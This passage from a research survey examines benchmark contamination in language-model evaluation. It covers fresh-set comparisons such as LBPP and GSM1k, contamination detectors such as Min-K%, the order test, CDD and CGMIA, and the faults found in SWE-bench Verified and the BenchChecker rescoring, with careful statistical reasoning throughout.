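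Perfect recall would have added 75 points, so 64 presentations produced only a small part of the possible gain. An arbitrary link between a key and a number may be harder to retain than a sensible program. Singh also applied the adapters at well below full scale, which presumably weakened their effect. The sizes of the gains are therefore weak evidence of how much leaked HumanEval solutions would add.

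The gains were still 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points with renamed tables and fields. But the key, which has no equivalent in a reworded HumanEval problem, stayed the same in every version, and a model that has memorized what goes with the key can ignore the rest of the text.

### LBPP: a fresh set that was also harder

Developers rarely publish their training data, so a fresh set of problems is the more practical test for most released models. In 2024, Matton and colleagues tested 28 models on HumanEval and their own benchmark, LBPP, and every model did worse on LBPP. They report that the largest drop among leading models was 43%, which appears to mean percentage points, since Claude 3 Haiku, for example, fell from 77% to 34%. Mistral Large fell from first place to fifth.

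These drops do not measure contamination, because Matton and colleagues deliberately chose harder problems for LBPP. A model that had never seen any HumanEval problem would also score lower on LBPP, and nobody knows by how much. This drop may also vary between models, because two models that are equally good at easy exercises can differ widely on hard ones.

Their experiment with the synthetic dataset evol-instruct avoids part of this problem by comparing the same model with and without the added data. The data raised the model's HumanEval score by 9% but did not raise its LBPP score. If the data had made the model a better programmer in general, one would expect some improvement on LBPP too.

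Even this result is uncertain with so few problems. A comparison between two models on a set of this size typically has a standard error of about 4 points. If the 9% means percentage points, the difference between gains of 9 and 0 has a standard error of nearly 6, so it could be due to chance. Two versions of the same model usually agree on more problems than two different models do, which would make the evidence for a real difference somewhat stronger.

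### GSM1k: a fresh set matched for difficulty

The most careful comparison with new problems comes from mathematics. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, by Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), human annotators at the company Scale AI wrote 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. The annotators aimed for the same number of solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched.

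They checked the match in three ways:

- Annotators saw four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Other annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8k and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models too old to have trained on GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets.

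LBPP had no equivalent of the last check, which is especially useful because it shows how far a model falls when contamination is impossible.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right.

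Contamination seems to explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest (0.36). Llemma's developers reported that its training data included a few GSM8k problems, yet the Llemma models showed almost no drop. Another model had one of the largest drops without assigning the text especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or used GSM8k scores to choose which version of a model to release.

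Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' good results. The models' developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have been able to solve such problems even without having seen them. They favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. A strong model also has little to gain from leaked answers, since one that can solve 95% of a benchmark unaided can gain at most 5 points. The same limit applies to HumanEval now that the best models solve nearly all of it.

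### How much contamination could HumanEval hide?

GSM1k's 1,205 problems were enough to detect a drop of 8 points. When a model scores near 50%, the difference between its scores on two separate sets of that size has a standard error of 2 points. With 164 problems in each set, the standard error would be 5.5 points and the same drop would not be statistically significant.

Researchers who can search the training data can instead compare seen and unseen problems, as Riddell and colleagues did, but this splits an already small benchmark into even smaller parts. Their search of the Stack left groups of 31 and 133 HumanEval problems. If a model solves about half of each group, the standard error of the difference is

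√( 0.25/31 + 0.25/133 ) = 0.0997, or about 10 points

The gap must be at least 1.96 times its standard error, or about 20 points, to be significant. Nearly all of the error comes from the group of 31. With an even split of 82 and 82, the threshold would still be about 15 points.

For 80% power, the true gap would have to be 28 points. The controlled experiments often found smaller effects:

| True gain on the seen problems | Chance of detecting it |
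|---|---|
| 6 points (LeakScale average) | about 10% |
| 10 points | about 17% |
| 17 points (exact copies of MBPP) | about 38% |
| 28 points | about 80% |

StarCoderBase's 42-point gap between matched and unmatched problems is far above this range. HumanEval can therefore reveal severe contamination but will usually miss moderate contamination. Detecting a 10-point gain with 80% power would take about 1,280 problems if the same share had leaked.

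Averaging many answers per problem would lower the 20-point threshold. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, unlimited answers would reduce it to about 11 points. Extra answers would not help if the seen problems were easier to begin with.

A missed effect can still matter. A 20-point gain on 31 of the 164 problems raises the overall score by 3.8 points, or about six problems, and developers have often claimed progress from smaller leads.

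### Do the rankings change?

Riddell and colleagues found that removing the matched problems did not change the models' ranking. Matton and colleagues say their results contrast with this, because the ranking differed between HumanEval and LBPP.

The two studies made different comparisons. Riddell and colleagues tested a few open models, some with widely different scores, and kept most of the HumanEval problems. Matton and colleagues compared 28 models, many with nearly equal scores, on a different, harder set of problems. Rankings would have changed in that comparison even without contamination.

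Most of the changes in rank were also small. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.95, and only one model, Claude 3 Haiku, moved more than four places. Mistral Large fell from first on HumanEval to fifth on LBPP, but its lead on HumanEval was small enough to be chance. On LBPP, only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were clearly ahead of it. The models in third and fourth place led it by 3 to 4 points, which could also be chance.

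Contamination can change a ranking only if it helps some models more than others and the models' scores would be close without it. Some model families dropped by several points on GSM1k and others not at all, which suggests that contamination often helps models unequally. Scores on HumanEval are also often close, but a difference of a few points could just as easily be chance.

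## Can contamination be detected without seeing the training data?

Contamination can sometimes be detected without seeing the training data, but not reliably for a benchmark like HumanEval. Most detection methods work better on long texts than on short functions, and the method with the firmest statistical basis has only worked on test sets several times larger than HumanEval. Many methods also fail to distinguish a model that remembers an answer from one that finds the problem easy.

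Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether its training data contained a given text. Some methods need only the text a model writes, while others need the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Researchers often report a detector's accuracy as an AUC, the probability that the detector gives a text from the training data a higher score than a text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

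### How probable is the text?

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the text it reads, so a benchmark problem in the training data should look unusually probable. The simplest measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( − average log probability of the tokens )

A perplexity of 2 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Low perplexity suggests that the text may have been in the training data, but ordinary text also has low perplexity. Any model trained on a lot of Python can easily predict `for i in range(n):`, even if the program containing that line wasn't in its training data.

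Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore look only at the tokens that the model finds least probable. An unseen text usually contains a few surprising words, and a model that has seen the text should find them less surprising. Their score, Min-K%, is

Min-K% = (1/E) × sum of log p(token | preceding tokens), over the k% least probable tokens

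where E is the number of tokens in the sum. A higher score suggests exposure. In their trials, k = 20 worked best.

Suppose a model gives every token in a ten-token text a probability of 0.6. In a second ten-token text, it gives eight tokens a probability of 0.94 and the other two 0.1. Both texts have a perplexity of 1.67, so perplexity cannot distinguish them. With k = 20, Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the two least probable tokens, which gives −0.51 for the first text and −2.30 for the second. The first text is more likely to have been in the training data, because the model gave none of its tokens a very low probability.

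Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on Wikipedia articles. They used old articles as seen text and articles about events from 2023 onwards, after the models were trained, as unseen text. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. Some of this performance may reflect the difference in subject matter, since a model would assign low probability to new names and events in any case. Detection improved with longer texts and larger models.

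They also planted questions from four benchmarks, none of them code benchmarks, in 27 million tokens of training text and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it once. The average AUC rose to 0.86 for Min-K% and 0.84 for perplexity, but it depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. On one benchmark, cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered the AUC of Min-K% from 0.91 to 0.64.

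Such a method has few tokens to use when a function is short. The reference solution to problem 42, `return [(e + 1) for e in l]`, has about twelve tokens if each name and symbol counts as one, so Min-K% would depend on two of them. One might be the unnecessary bracket before the first `e`, to which a model trained on the solution would assign a high probability. This would be a good clue to contamination, but evidence from a single token is weak.

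A later version, Min-K%++, subtracts the average log probability of the tokens the model might have produced at each point from that of the actual token, then divides the result by the standard deviation. According to *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026), this addresses the original's dependence on text length and its unstable scores on short texts. Min-K%++ still needs token probabilities, as does *Gap-K%* (2026), a similar but more recent method.

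### Does the model prefer the published order?

A benchmark file lists its problems in a fixed order, and people often copy the whole file, so a model trained on the copies may learn that order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) bases a statistical test on this. If the benchmark's makers put the problems in random order, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to assign a high probability to that order than to any other.

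In the basic version, the tester joins all the problems into one text in the published order and computes its log probability. The tester then does the same for m random shuffles of the problems. The p-value is

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If a model assigns the benchmark's published order a higher probability than each of 99 random shuffles, p is 0.01. A tester who flags every p-value of 0.05 or less will wrongly flag an unexposed model at most 5% of the time. Perplexity thresholds have no such guarantee. Comparing orderings also avoids confusing easy problems with memorised ones, because every ordering contains the same problems.

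The basic version needs many shuffles to reach a very low p-value. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into groups of neighbouring problems and shuffle only within each group. For each group they compute

s = log probability of the published order − average log probability of the shuffled orders

and use a t-test to check whether s is above zero on average. The published order only has to be more probable than average in most groups, not more probable than nearly every shuffle of the whole file.

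To try this out, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text with ten test sets planted in it. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and missed all three that appeared once. In further runs, detection became reliable at around four copies of a test set.

The smallest set the test detected had 544 questions, more than three times as many as HumanEval's 164, and appeared 100 times in the training data. The test missed a set of 500 questions and two sets of 1,000, but each of these appeared only once. The experiment therefore does not show how small a set the test can detect, or whether it works on a set the size of HumanEval.

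The method Oren and colleagues used may have difficulty detecting contamination with HumanEval because the benchmark is small. Dividing it into 50 groups, as they did, would put about three problems in each, with only six possible orders. They got their best results on sets of 1,000 questions divided into 10 to 20 groups, or 50 to 100 questions per group. With the same number of groups, HumanEval would have only 8 to 16 problems in each. Detection may be easier, however, because GitHub holds many copies of the whole HumanEval dataset, and today's models are much larger than the one in the experiment and probably memorise more.

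The p-value is valid only if the published order is random. When Oren and colleagues applied the test to the 57 files of MMLU, it flagged 14 of them for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for a model trained only on medical papers. Neither model could have learned the order from MMLU, so those files are probably not in random order. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark makers to shuffle their problems and to state that they did.

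One test checks whether a model assigns higher probability to a benchmark's examples in their published order than in shuffled order. On eight benchmarks and four open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, it found little sign of contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every model it tested except the base version of Gemma, with p-values below 0.001. The multilingual benchmarks may really be more contaminated, but the test could also give this result without contamination if the examples in their files were not in random order.

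### Can the model finish the problem?

A tester who can see only a model's output can quote part of a benchmark item and ask for the rest. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, do this with two prompts. The guided prompt names the dataset and the split the item comes from, quotes the beginning of the item, and asks the model to finish it exactly as in the dataset. The general prompt quotes the same beginning without naming the dataset. If the model's completion is much closer to the original with the guided prompt than with the general one, the model has probably seen the dataset.

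In one item, a dog chases a cat, which runs up a tree and waits at the top. GPT-4 produced the dataset's next sentence word for word when given the guided prompt, but wrote a different sentence with roughly the same meaning when given the general prompt.

The test uses ten items from each part of a dataset and has two ways of deciding whether that part is contaminated. One checks whether the guided completions are significantly closer to the originals than the unguided ones are. The other uses GPT-4 to compare the completions with the originals, and flags the whole part if there is at least one exact match or at least two near-exact ones. Across seven datasets, the second method agreed with human experts 92% to 100% of the time.

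That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the experts also judged from the completions, without knowing what was in the training data. A smaller experiment gives better evidence. Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on three datasets, and the method then found exact copies from all three.

None of the seven datasets contains code, where the method's results are harder to interpret. HumanEval already asks the model to finish a function, and a good programmer may reproduce a one-line reference solution by chance. Arbitrary details are better evidence. For example, one unit test for problem 42 uses a list of nine numbers that nobody could work out from the description. A model that reproduced the list would almost certainly have seen the tests. Matton and colleagues similarly removed information from HumanEval prompts and still got the exact reference solutions, and OpenAI has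 probed models for details of SWE-bench Verified.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used several methods to audit six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They hid a wrong answer option or a long word in each of 513 MMLU questions and asked the models to restore it. These probes flagged 72.5% of the questions on average, while a web search flagged 13.8%. The 72.5% is not a contamination rate, because language models are trained to predict missing words from context, and the audit had no unseen questions to show how often they succeed without prior exposure.

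The audit did not test code generation. Its closest test used about 17 college computer science questions. Average accuracy fell from 67.7% to 54.1% after GPT-4o rewrote the questions to describe key terms indirectly. That drop of two or three questions per model could come from memorisation, harder wording or chance.

### Do repeated answers agree?

A programmer who remembers a solution will write nearly the same program every time. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, look for the same pattern in models. Their method, CDD, needs only the model's text and works in four steps:

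1. Have the model write one answer by choosing the most probable token at every step.
2. Have it write many more answers with some randomness (50 in their experiments).
3. Measure the edit distance between each random answer and the first one, in tokens instead of characters.
4. Compute the share of random answers that are within a small distance of the first, and flag the problem if the share is above a threshold.

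CDD's default distance is 5% of the length of the longest answer. When that answer has 40 tokens, another answer counts as close if it differs by at most two tokens. The default threshold is 1%, so one close answer out of 50 is enough to flag contamination. Because CDD does not use the published solution, it can detect a model that has memorised a reworded version.

Dong and colleagues justify the method by pointing out that if each token has a probability of 0.95, the chance of repeating a given run of 100 tokens is under 1%. The argument is much weaker for short functions. For a twelve-token solution, like the one for problem 42, the chance is 54%. Nearly all correct answers to that problem look alike, so a model can repeat itself without having memorised anything.

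For their main test, Dong and colleagues trained two code models on HumanEval and two general models on GSM8K. They varied the number of passes, the learning rate and the amount of other training data, and included reworded problems. These are the resulting AUCs:

| Method | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| CDD | 0.76 | 0.85 |

On HumanEval, perplexity detected contamination no better than guessing, and Min-K% did only slightly better. The lowest learning rate was 5,000 times smaller than the middle one, so some of the models labelled as contaminated had probably hardly changed. All the methods would probably look better if every contaminated model had learned something from the leaked problems.

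Dong and colleagues then applied CDD to the June and November 2023 versions of ChatGPT. They used a stricter rule that flagged a problem only if more than 20% of the answers were identical to the first. For comparison, they rewrote HumanEval with new function signatures and descriptions in German, French and Chinese, and collected 90 recent problems from the easiest level on Codeforces.

| Problems | Solved, June | Flagged, June | Solved, November | Flagged, November |
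|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 61.3% | 23.8% | 72.5% | 41.5% |
| HumanEval, rewritten | 43.0% | 9.8% | 46.8% | 11.0% |
| New Codeforces problems | 6.2% | 0% | 7.9% | 0% |

They conclude that ChatGPT's training data probably contained HumanEval. That is plausible, but the Codeforces problems are a poor control because ChatGPT solved almost none of them, and a model that cannot solve a problem will seldom write the same program ten times out of 50. The rewritten problems are a better control, although the new language and signature may also make answers more varied. A fair test would need unseen problems that ChatGPT solved about as often as HumanEval's.

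The same paper uses repeated answers to correct inflated scores. Its method, TED, discards programs that differ from the first answer by two tokens or fewer, removes duplicates, and computes pass@1 from the rest. In one experiment, training a model on HumanEval for 20 passes raised its score from 21.9% to 93.0%, and TED lowered it to 30.8%. TED barely changed the score of the clean version. But on an easy problem like 42, TED would discard most of a strong model's correct answers, so it could understate the ability of models much better than this one.

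### A detector trained on code benchmarks

The methods so far each depend mainly on one signal. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine several signals in CGMIA, a detector built for code benchmarks. They take a model they control, called a "shadow model", and train it on some of a benchmark's problems. They have it write five programs for each of those problems and for each of an equal number it was not trained on.

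For each program, they record whether it passes the tests, its perplexity, and two measures of its similarity to the reference solution. They also use CodeBERT, an embedding model for code, to represent the meaning of the programs and the reference solution. They train a classifier on these features to separate the seen problems from the unseen ones, then apply it to programs from the model under investigation. The method requires token probabilities for the programs that the model writes, which some commercial services provide. Min-K% and the order test instead need probabilities for text that the tester supplies.

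Zhao and colleagues tested CGMIA on eight benchmarks, including the Python and Java versions of HumanEval. They compared it with eight baselines: three published detectors for code and five general machine-learning classifiers. CGMIA had the highest average AUC for every model in the main experiment, between 0.09 and 0.13 above the best baseline. Its accuracy depended a lot on the setting:

| Setting | Average AUC |
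|---|---|
| Planted problems, same model as shadow | 0.89–0.95 |
| Planted problems, different model as shadow | 0.72–0.90 |
| Planted problems, StarCoder-3B | 0.73 |
| Real leak of APPS problems, StarCoder-7B | 0.62–0.65 |

In the first three settings, the models trained on the leaked problems many times shortly before the test. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this probably leaves a stronger trace than an accidental leak in pretraining. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

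They chose StarCoder-3B because they could check its pretraining data, and a search tool found none of the eight benchmarks in it. But the tool looks for matching runs of text, so it can miss reworded problems, and Yang and colleagues had found reworded HumanEval problems in StarCoder's data. The model may therefore have trained on versions of some supposedly unseen problems, which would make CGMIA look less accurate than it is.

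The last setting is the most realistic. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found 108 APPS problems in StarCoder-7B's pretraining data, and the model solved them 4.9 times as often as other APPS problems. CGMIA flagged 65% to 69% of these 108 problems. Its precision was only 0.59 to 0.64, which implies that it also flagged roughly 40% of the 108 other APPS problems used for comparison. Some of those may also have been in the pretraining data, since nobody had confirmed that they were absent.

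To measure a contamination detector's accuracy, researchers need to know which problems a model has seen. For most models only the developer could know this, so researchers usually add problems to the training data themselves. Their results may not apply to accidental leaks.

### What post-training does to the evidence

Post-training now usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Wang, Li and colleagues studied how such training affects ten contamination detectors in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025). They used six mathematics and science benchmarks and showed the models half the questions, with worked solutions, before reinforcement learning.

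For a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, this exposure raised the average score by 8.8 points compared with clean training. Several likelihood methods, including Min-K%, detected it with an AUC of about 0.73. Another method reached 0.89, but it assumes the tester has data like the model's training data.

The detectors became less accurate after reinforcement learning on clean problems, and less accurate still with more training. The benefit of contamination faded more slowly, and the contaminated model still scored 5 points higher than one that had gone through the same stages without exposure.

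Reinforcement learning makes a model more confident in its answers in general. In the experiment, it narrowed the gap between the probabilities of answers to seen and unseen questions, which the detectors rely on. CDD may have a related problem, because agreement between a model's answers is weaker evidence of memorisation if post-training makes them more alike on every question.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues exposed models that could already reason to benchmark questions at the end of training. Scores rose a lot, but almost all the detectors did little better than guessing. The models also became more confident on unseen questions from the same benchmarks. The gains in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments similarly spread to unseen problems. A developer could probably hide contamination from current detectors.

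A benchmark can also leak into reinforcement learning. The model then learns from rewards for its own answers, so it may never see a reference solution that a detector could look for. Using benchmark questions this way made no significant difference to scores in Wang and colleagues' short training runs, but a longer run could have a larger effect. Singh notes that Tao and colleagues (2025) have proposed a detector for this kind of contamination.

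None of these experiments used a code benchmark. HumanEval may behave somewhat differently because its full solutions are public, so a model can memorise the exact text in pretraining. But many models tested on HumanEval have been through similar post-training, and a detector's accuracy on a base model is a poor guide to its accuracy on these models.

### What a positive or negative result supports

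A low p-value on the order test is good evidence that a model was trained on the benchmark file, if the problems are in random order. Reproducing an arbitrary detail, such as the numbers in a hidden unit test, is good evidence that the model has seen that problem. A flag from CDD or CGMIA is much weaker evidence, especially on an easy problem.

A detector's flags are least reliable when few problems have leaked. Suppose a model's training data contained 16 of HumanEval's 164 problems, and a detector was as accurate as CGMIA was on APPS. It would flag about 11 of the 16, but also about 60 of the other 148. Only around 15% of the flagged problems would actually have leaked, and using the share of problems flagged as the contamination rate would give an estimate of more than 40% instead of 10%.

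Testing more models produces more false positives. If none of 30 models has seen a benchmark, independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 have a 79% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests brings that chance back to at most 5%. The new threshold is 0.0017, and the basic order test needs at least 599 shuffles to reach it. Oren and colleagues' most suspicious result, a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions, was one of about 30 tests. They describe it as on the boundary of significance after such a correction.

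CDD and guided completion do not come with a known false-positive rate. A tester can estimate one by running the same method on problems that the model cannot have seen and that are about as hard for it as the benchmark's. GSM1k would be suitable for GSM8k, but none of the benchmarks discussed so far matches HumanEval as closely.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Oren and colleagues infer from test sets they planted in training data that a model with no significant result is unlikely to have seen most of the benchmarks more than 2 to 10 times. This inference applies only to complete copies in the published order, and it would be doubtful for a set as small as HumanEval. The order test would miss reworded problems and solutions scattered across separate projects. A model may also benefit from having seen a problem that it fails to recite. In Singh's experiment, exposure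 raised scores although the models recalled few of the answers.

Even proof that a model saw a benchmark's problems in training would not show how much this helped it. For example, a model that reproduces HumanEval's Fibonacci function word for word could probably have written it without having seen it.

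## Do larger benchmarks collected from public repositories avoid the trade-off?

Hand-written problems are new, but there are few of them. Benchmark makers can collect thousands of problems from public repositories, because programmers have already written the descriptions, solutions and tests. But the solutions are public from the start, and many of the tests reject correct programs. Expert review reduced SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, to 500 problems, and a later audit still found contamination and faulty tests among them.

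### How a GitHub issue becomes a problem

Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023, with problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer who has a fix submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, usually with new tests. If the maintainers accept the change, they merge it into the code and close the issue.

Software can turn each resolved issue into a benchmark problem. The issue's text becomes the description, the programmer's change becomes the reference solution (or gold patch), and the project's tests are used to score solutions. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a solution must pass both tests that fail on the old code and pass only after a correct fix, and tests that pass before and after the fix, which catch changes that break something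 else. The model gets the issue and the old version of the whole project, but not the tests.

One problem comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. In Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so a username could end in a line break. The gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

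Nobody had to write this problem or its solution for SWE-bench, whereas the makers of ClassEval needed about five hours for each of theirs. But the fix was already online as part of Django before SWE-bench existed. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, searched for the gold patches of SWE-bench Verified, the 500-problem version, and found 78.9% of them in The Stack v2, a collection of public code that ends in September 2023. SWE-bench came out the following month, so these copies came from the projects and not from the benchmark.

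### From 1,699 problems to 500

The tests in a pull request check one particular change and can require things that the issue never mentions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gives an example in which the code must show a warning whenever someone uses a certain parameter, although the issue does not mention a warning. The test also requires the exact wording that the programmers chose in the pull request discussion, which the model cannot see.

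In 2024 OpenAI hired professional developers to find such faults. Three developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI published 500 of the problems (29%) as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, reports on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI used 93 developers. They did about 5,100 reviews, an average of 55 each.

Quality control therefore removed much of the benchmark's precision. With the variances from Miller's example and one answer per problem, 1,699 problems can detect a true difference of about 4.4 points with 80% power, and 500 can detect one of about 8 points, compared with 14 for HumanEval. The 500 problems may also give less precision than 500 independent ones would, because they come from only 12 projects. In September 2026, *SWE-bench Pro*, a page of published scores from the software company Morph, listed eight models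 between 80.0% and 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a range of three problems.

### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, so it had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked every flaw the engineers reported.

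On 23 February, OpenAI announced that 59.4% of the 138 problems had material faults in their tests or descriptions. (The counts below follow from the published percentages.)

| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a specific implementation detail | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

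A problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has the most common fault, which is that the tests require a detail missing from the issue. The issue is a request for Pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original programmer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses a different name fails with an import error.

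One problem comes from SymPy, a mathematics library, where a pull request fixed three separate issues in one function. The benchmark's description covers only one of these issues, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described issue and failed on the other two.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the problems, but it is unlikely to be near the 59.4% found in the audit, since OpenAI picked problems that were hard for o3. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

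Tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked maintainers to judge solutions that had passed the tests. METR reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. It adds that the models, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

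### Why faulty tests reward memory

Strong models should gain little from leaked answers, but only if a good enough programmer would pass every test. On SWE-bench Verified, a perfect programmer who could not guess the hidden requirements would fail up to 82 problems and might score only 84%. A model that remembered the original fixes could pass those problems too, so even the strongest model could gain up to 16 points from having seen the fixes.

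OpenAI first noticed this in its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly mention. Django added this parameter in version 4.1. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was added "around 4.1 or 4.2" and decided to include it.

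GPT-5.2 could have learned this from Django's release notes without reading the benchmark or the gold patch. A human expert on Django might know it too. But this knowledge does not help with a project the model has not read about, and people usually want the score to predict how a model will do on their own code.

Since the audit, scores have passed what a perfect programmer without inside knowledge might reach. Morph lists a developer-reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. If that covers all 500 problems, the model failed only 25, so it must have solved at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI called faulty. It may have memorized some solutions. Strong models may also be good at guessing names from the surrounding code, and OpenAI may have been too pessimistic about some of the problems. The total score is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

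### Asking the models what they remember

To find out whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had been trained on the benchmark, OpenAI had GPT-5 question them about each problem. GPT-5 received the problem's identification number, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to get a model to reveal details of the problem, and it could change its approach after each reply. A second model graded how much new, specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another check made sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and OpenAI's staff then read the examples it published.

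All three models reproduced specifics of some problems, but the published examples differ in strength:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the identification number of the Django username problem. It gave a close version of the description, the change from `$` to `\Z`, and the correct line numbers.
- **GPT-5.2** received a number and part of a description about logging in without a username. It wrote the two lines that the gold patch adds, `if username is None or password is None:` and `return`. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name. Its version would reject some valid logins.
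- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The gold patch deletes these lines, so they were in Astropy before the fix. Claude had clearly memorised part of the project, but anyone who takes the test receives that code anyway.

The Gemini example is hard to explain unless the model had seen the problem or its fix. But OpenAI's evidence does not show how much exposure raised the models' scores. OpenAI published selected examples, not the share of the 500 problems that each model could recall, and it reported no comparison with problems too recent for the models to have seen. It says models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but gives no figures.

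OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same.

### BenchChecker: estimating the effect on scores

Researchers can estimate the inflation by comparing a model's score on problems it has probably seen with its score on the rest. Wu and colleagues built BenchChecker, a two-stage tool that sorts problems into these two groups when a model's training data is secret.

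The first stage tests whether a model has read a given repository. BenchChecker picks pieces of code that recur within the repository, shows the model the beginning and checks whether it can supply a particular word. The word must be rare in other projects and hard to guess from the context. If a model that has not read the repository would get each word right with probability P₀, the p-value for k correct answers out of n is

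p = sum over i from k to n of [ C(n, i) × P₀^i × (1 − P₀)^(n − i) ]

For Python, P₀ = 0.08 worked best. With 50 words, a model without exposure would get about four right, and the probability of ten or more is 0.006. (BenchChecker also gives extra weight to words that are rarer or harder to guess.)

Without using the model, BenchChecker's second stage checks whether the fix was still in the repository at the model's training cutoff. Model developers usually collect recent versions of code, so a fix that was present at the cutoff was probably in the training data. If programmers had removed or rewritten the fix by then, BenchChecker counts the problem as clean.

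On six bug-fixing benchmarks, BenchChecker usually had an AUC of around 0.9, while Min-K% and three other methods that use token probabilities did little better than guessing. Wu and colleagues checked the answers against The Stack v2, which they describe as the training data of all three models they tested. But StarCoder and CodeGen2 came out in the spring of 2023, before the collection's September cutoff, so that description cannot be quite right for them.

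They then rescored published results on SWE-bench Verified. All 12 repositories appeared to be in every closed model's training data, so only the second stage separated contaminated problems from clean ones. For the ten best submissions, 149 to 174 of the 500 problems counted as clean. Scores on these were 4 to 8 points lower than on the full set, a relative drop of 5% to 12%.

Part of the drop arises because the clean problems are harder. For most of the ten submissions, only 29% of the problems that should take a programmer under 15 minutes counted as clean, compared with 60% of those that should take one to four hours. A long fix has more lines that someone may later rewrite, which probably explains the difference. The published counts make it possible to work out what each submission would have scored on the clean problems if it had done as well at each level of difficulty as it did on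 the full set:

| Model and agent software | All 500 problems | Expected on clean problems | Actual on clean problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed, TRAE | 78.8% | 76.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 71.8% | 68.7% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 70.4% | 67.3% | 62.1% |

The harder mix of problems accounts for roughly 40% to 60% of the drop in these three cases. The remaining drop is 2 to 5 points, and with so few problems, even 5 points is at the edge of what chance could produce.

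Wu and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, a relative drop of at least 20% on the problems that take one to four hours. But only 21 to 25 of these were clean. Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands, for example, solved 14 of the 42 problems and 6 of the 25 clean ones. If it had solved two more of the clean ones, the drop would have almost disappeared. All ten submissions show a drop, but they were tested on nearly the same few problems, so they are not ten independent confirmations.

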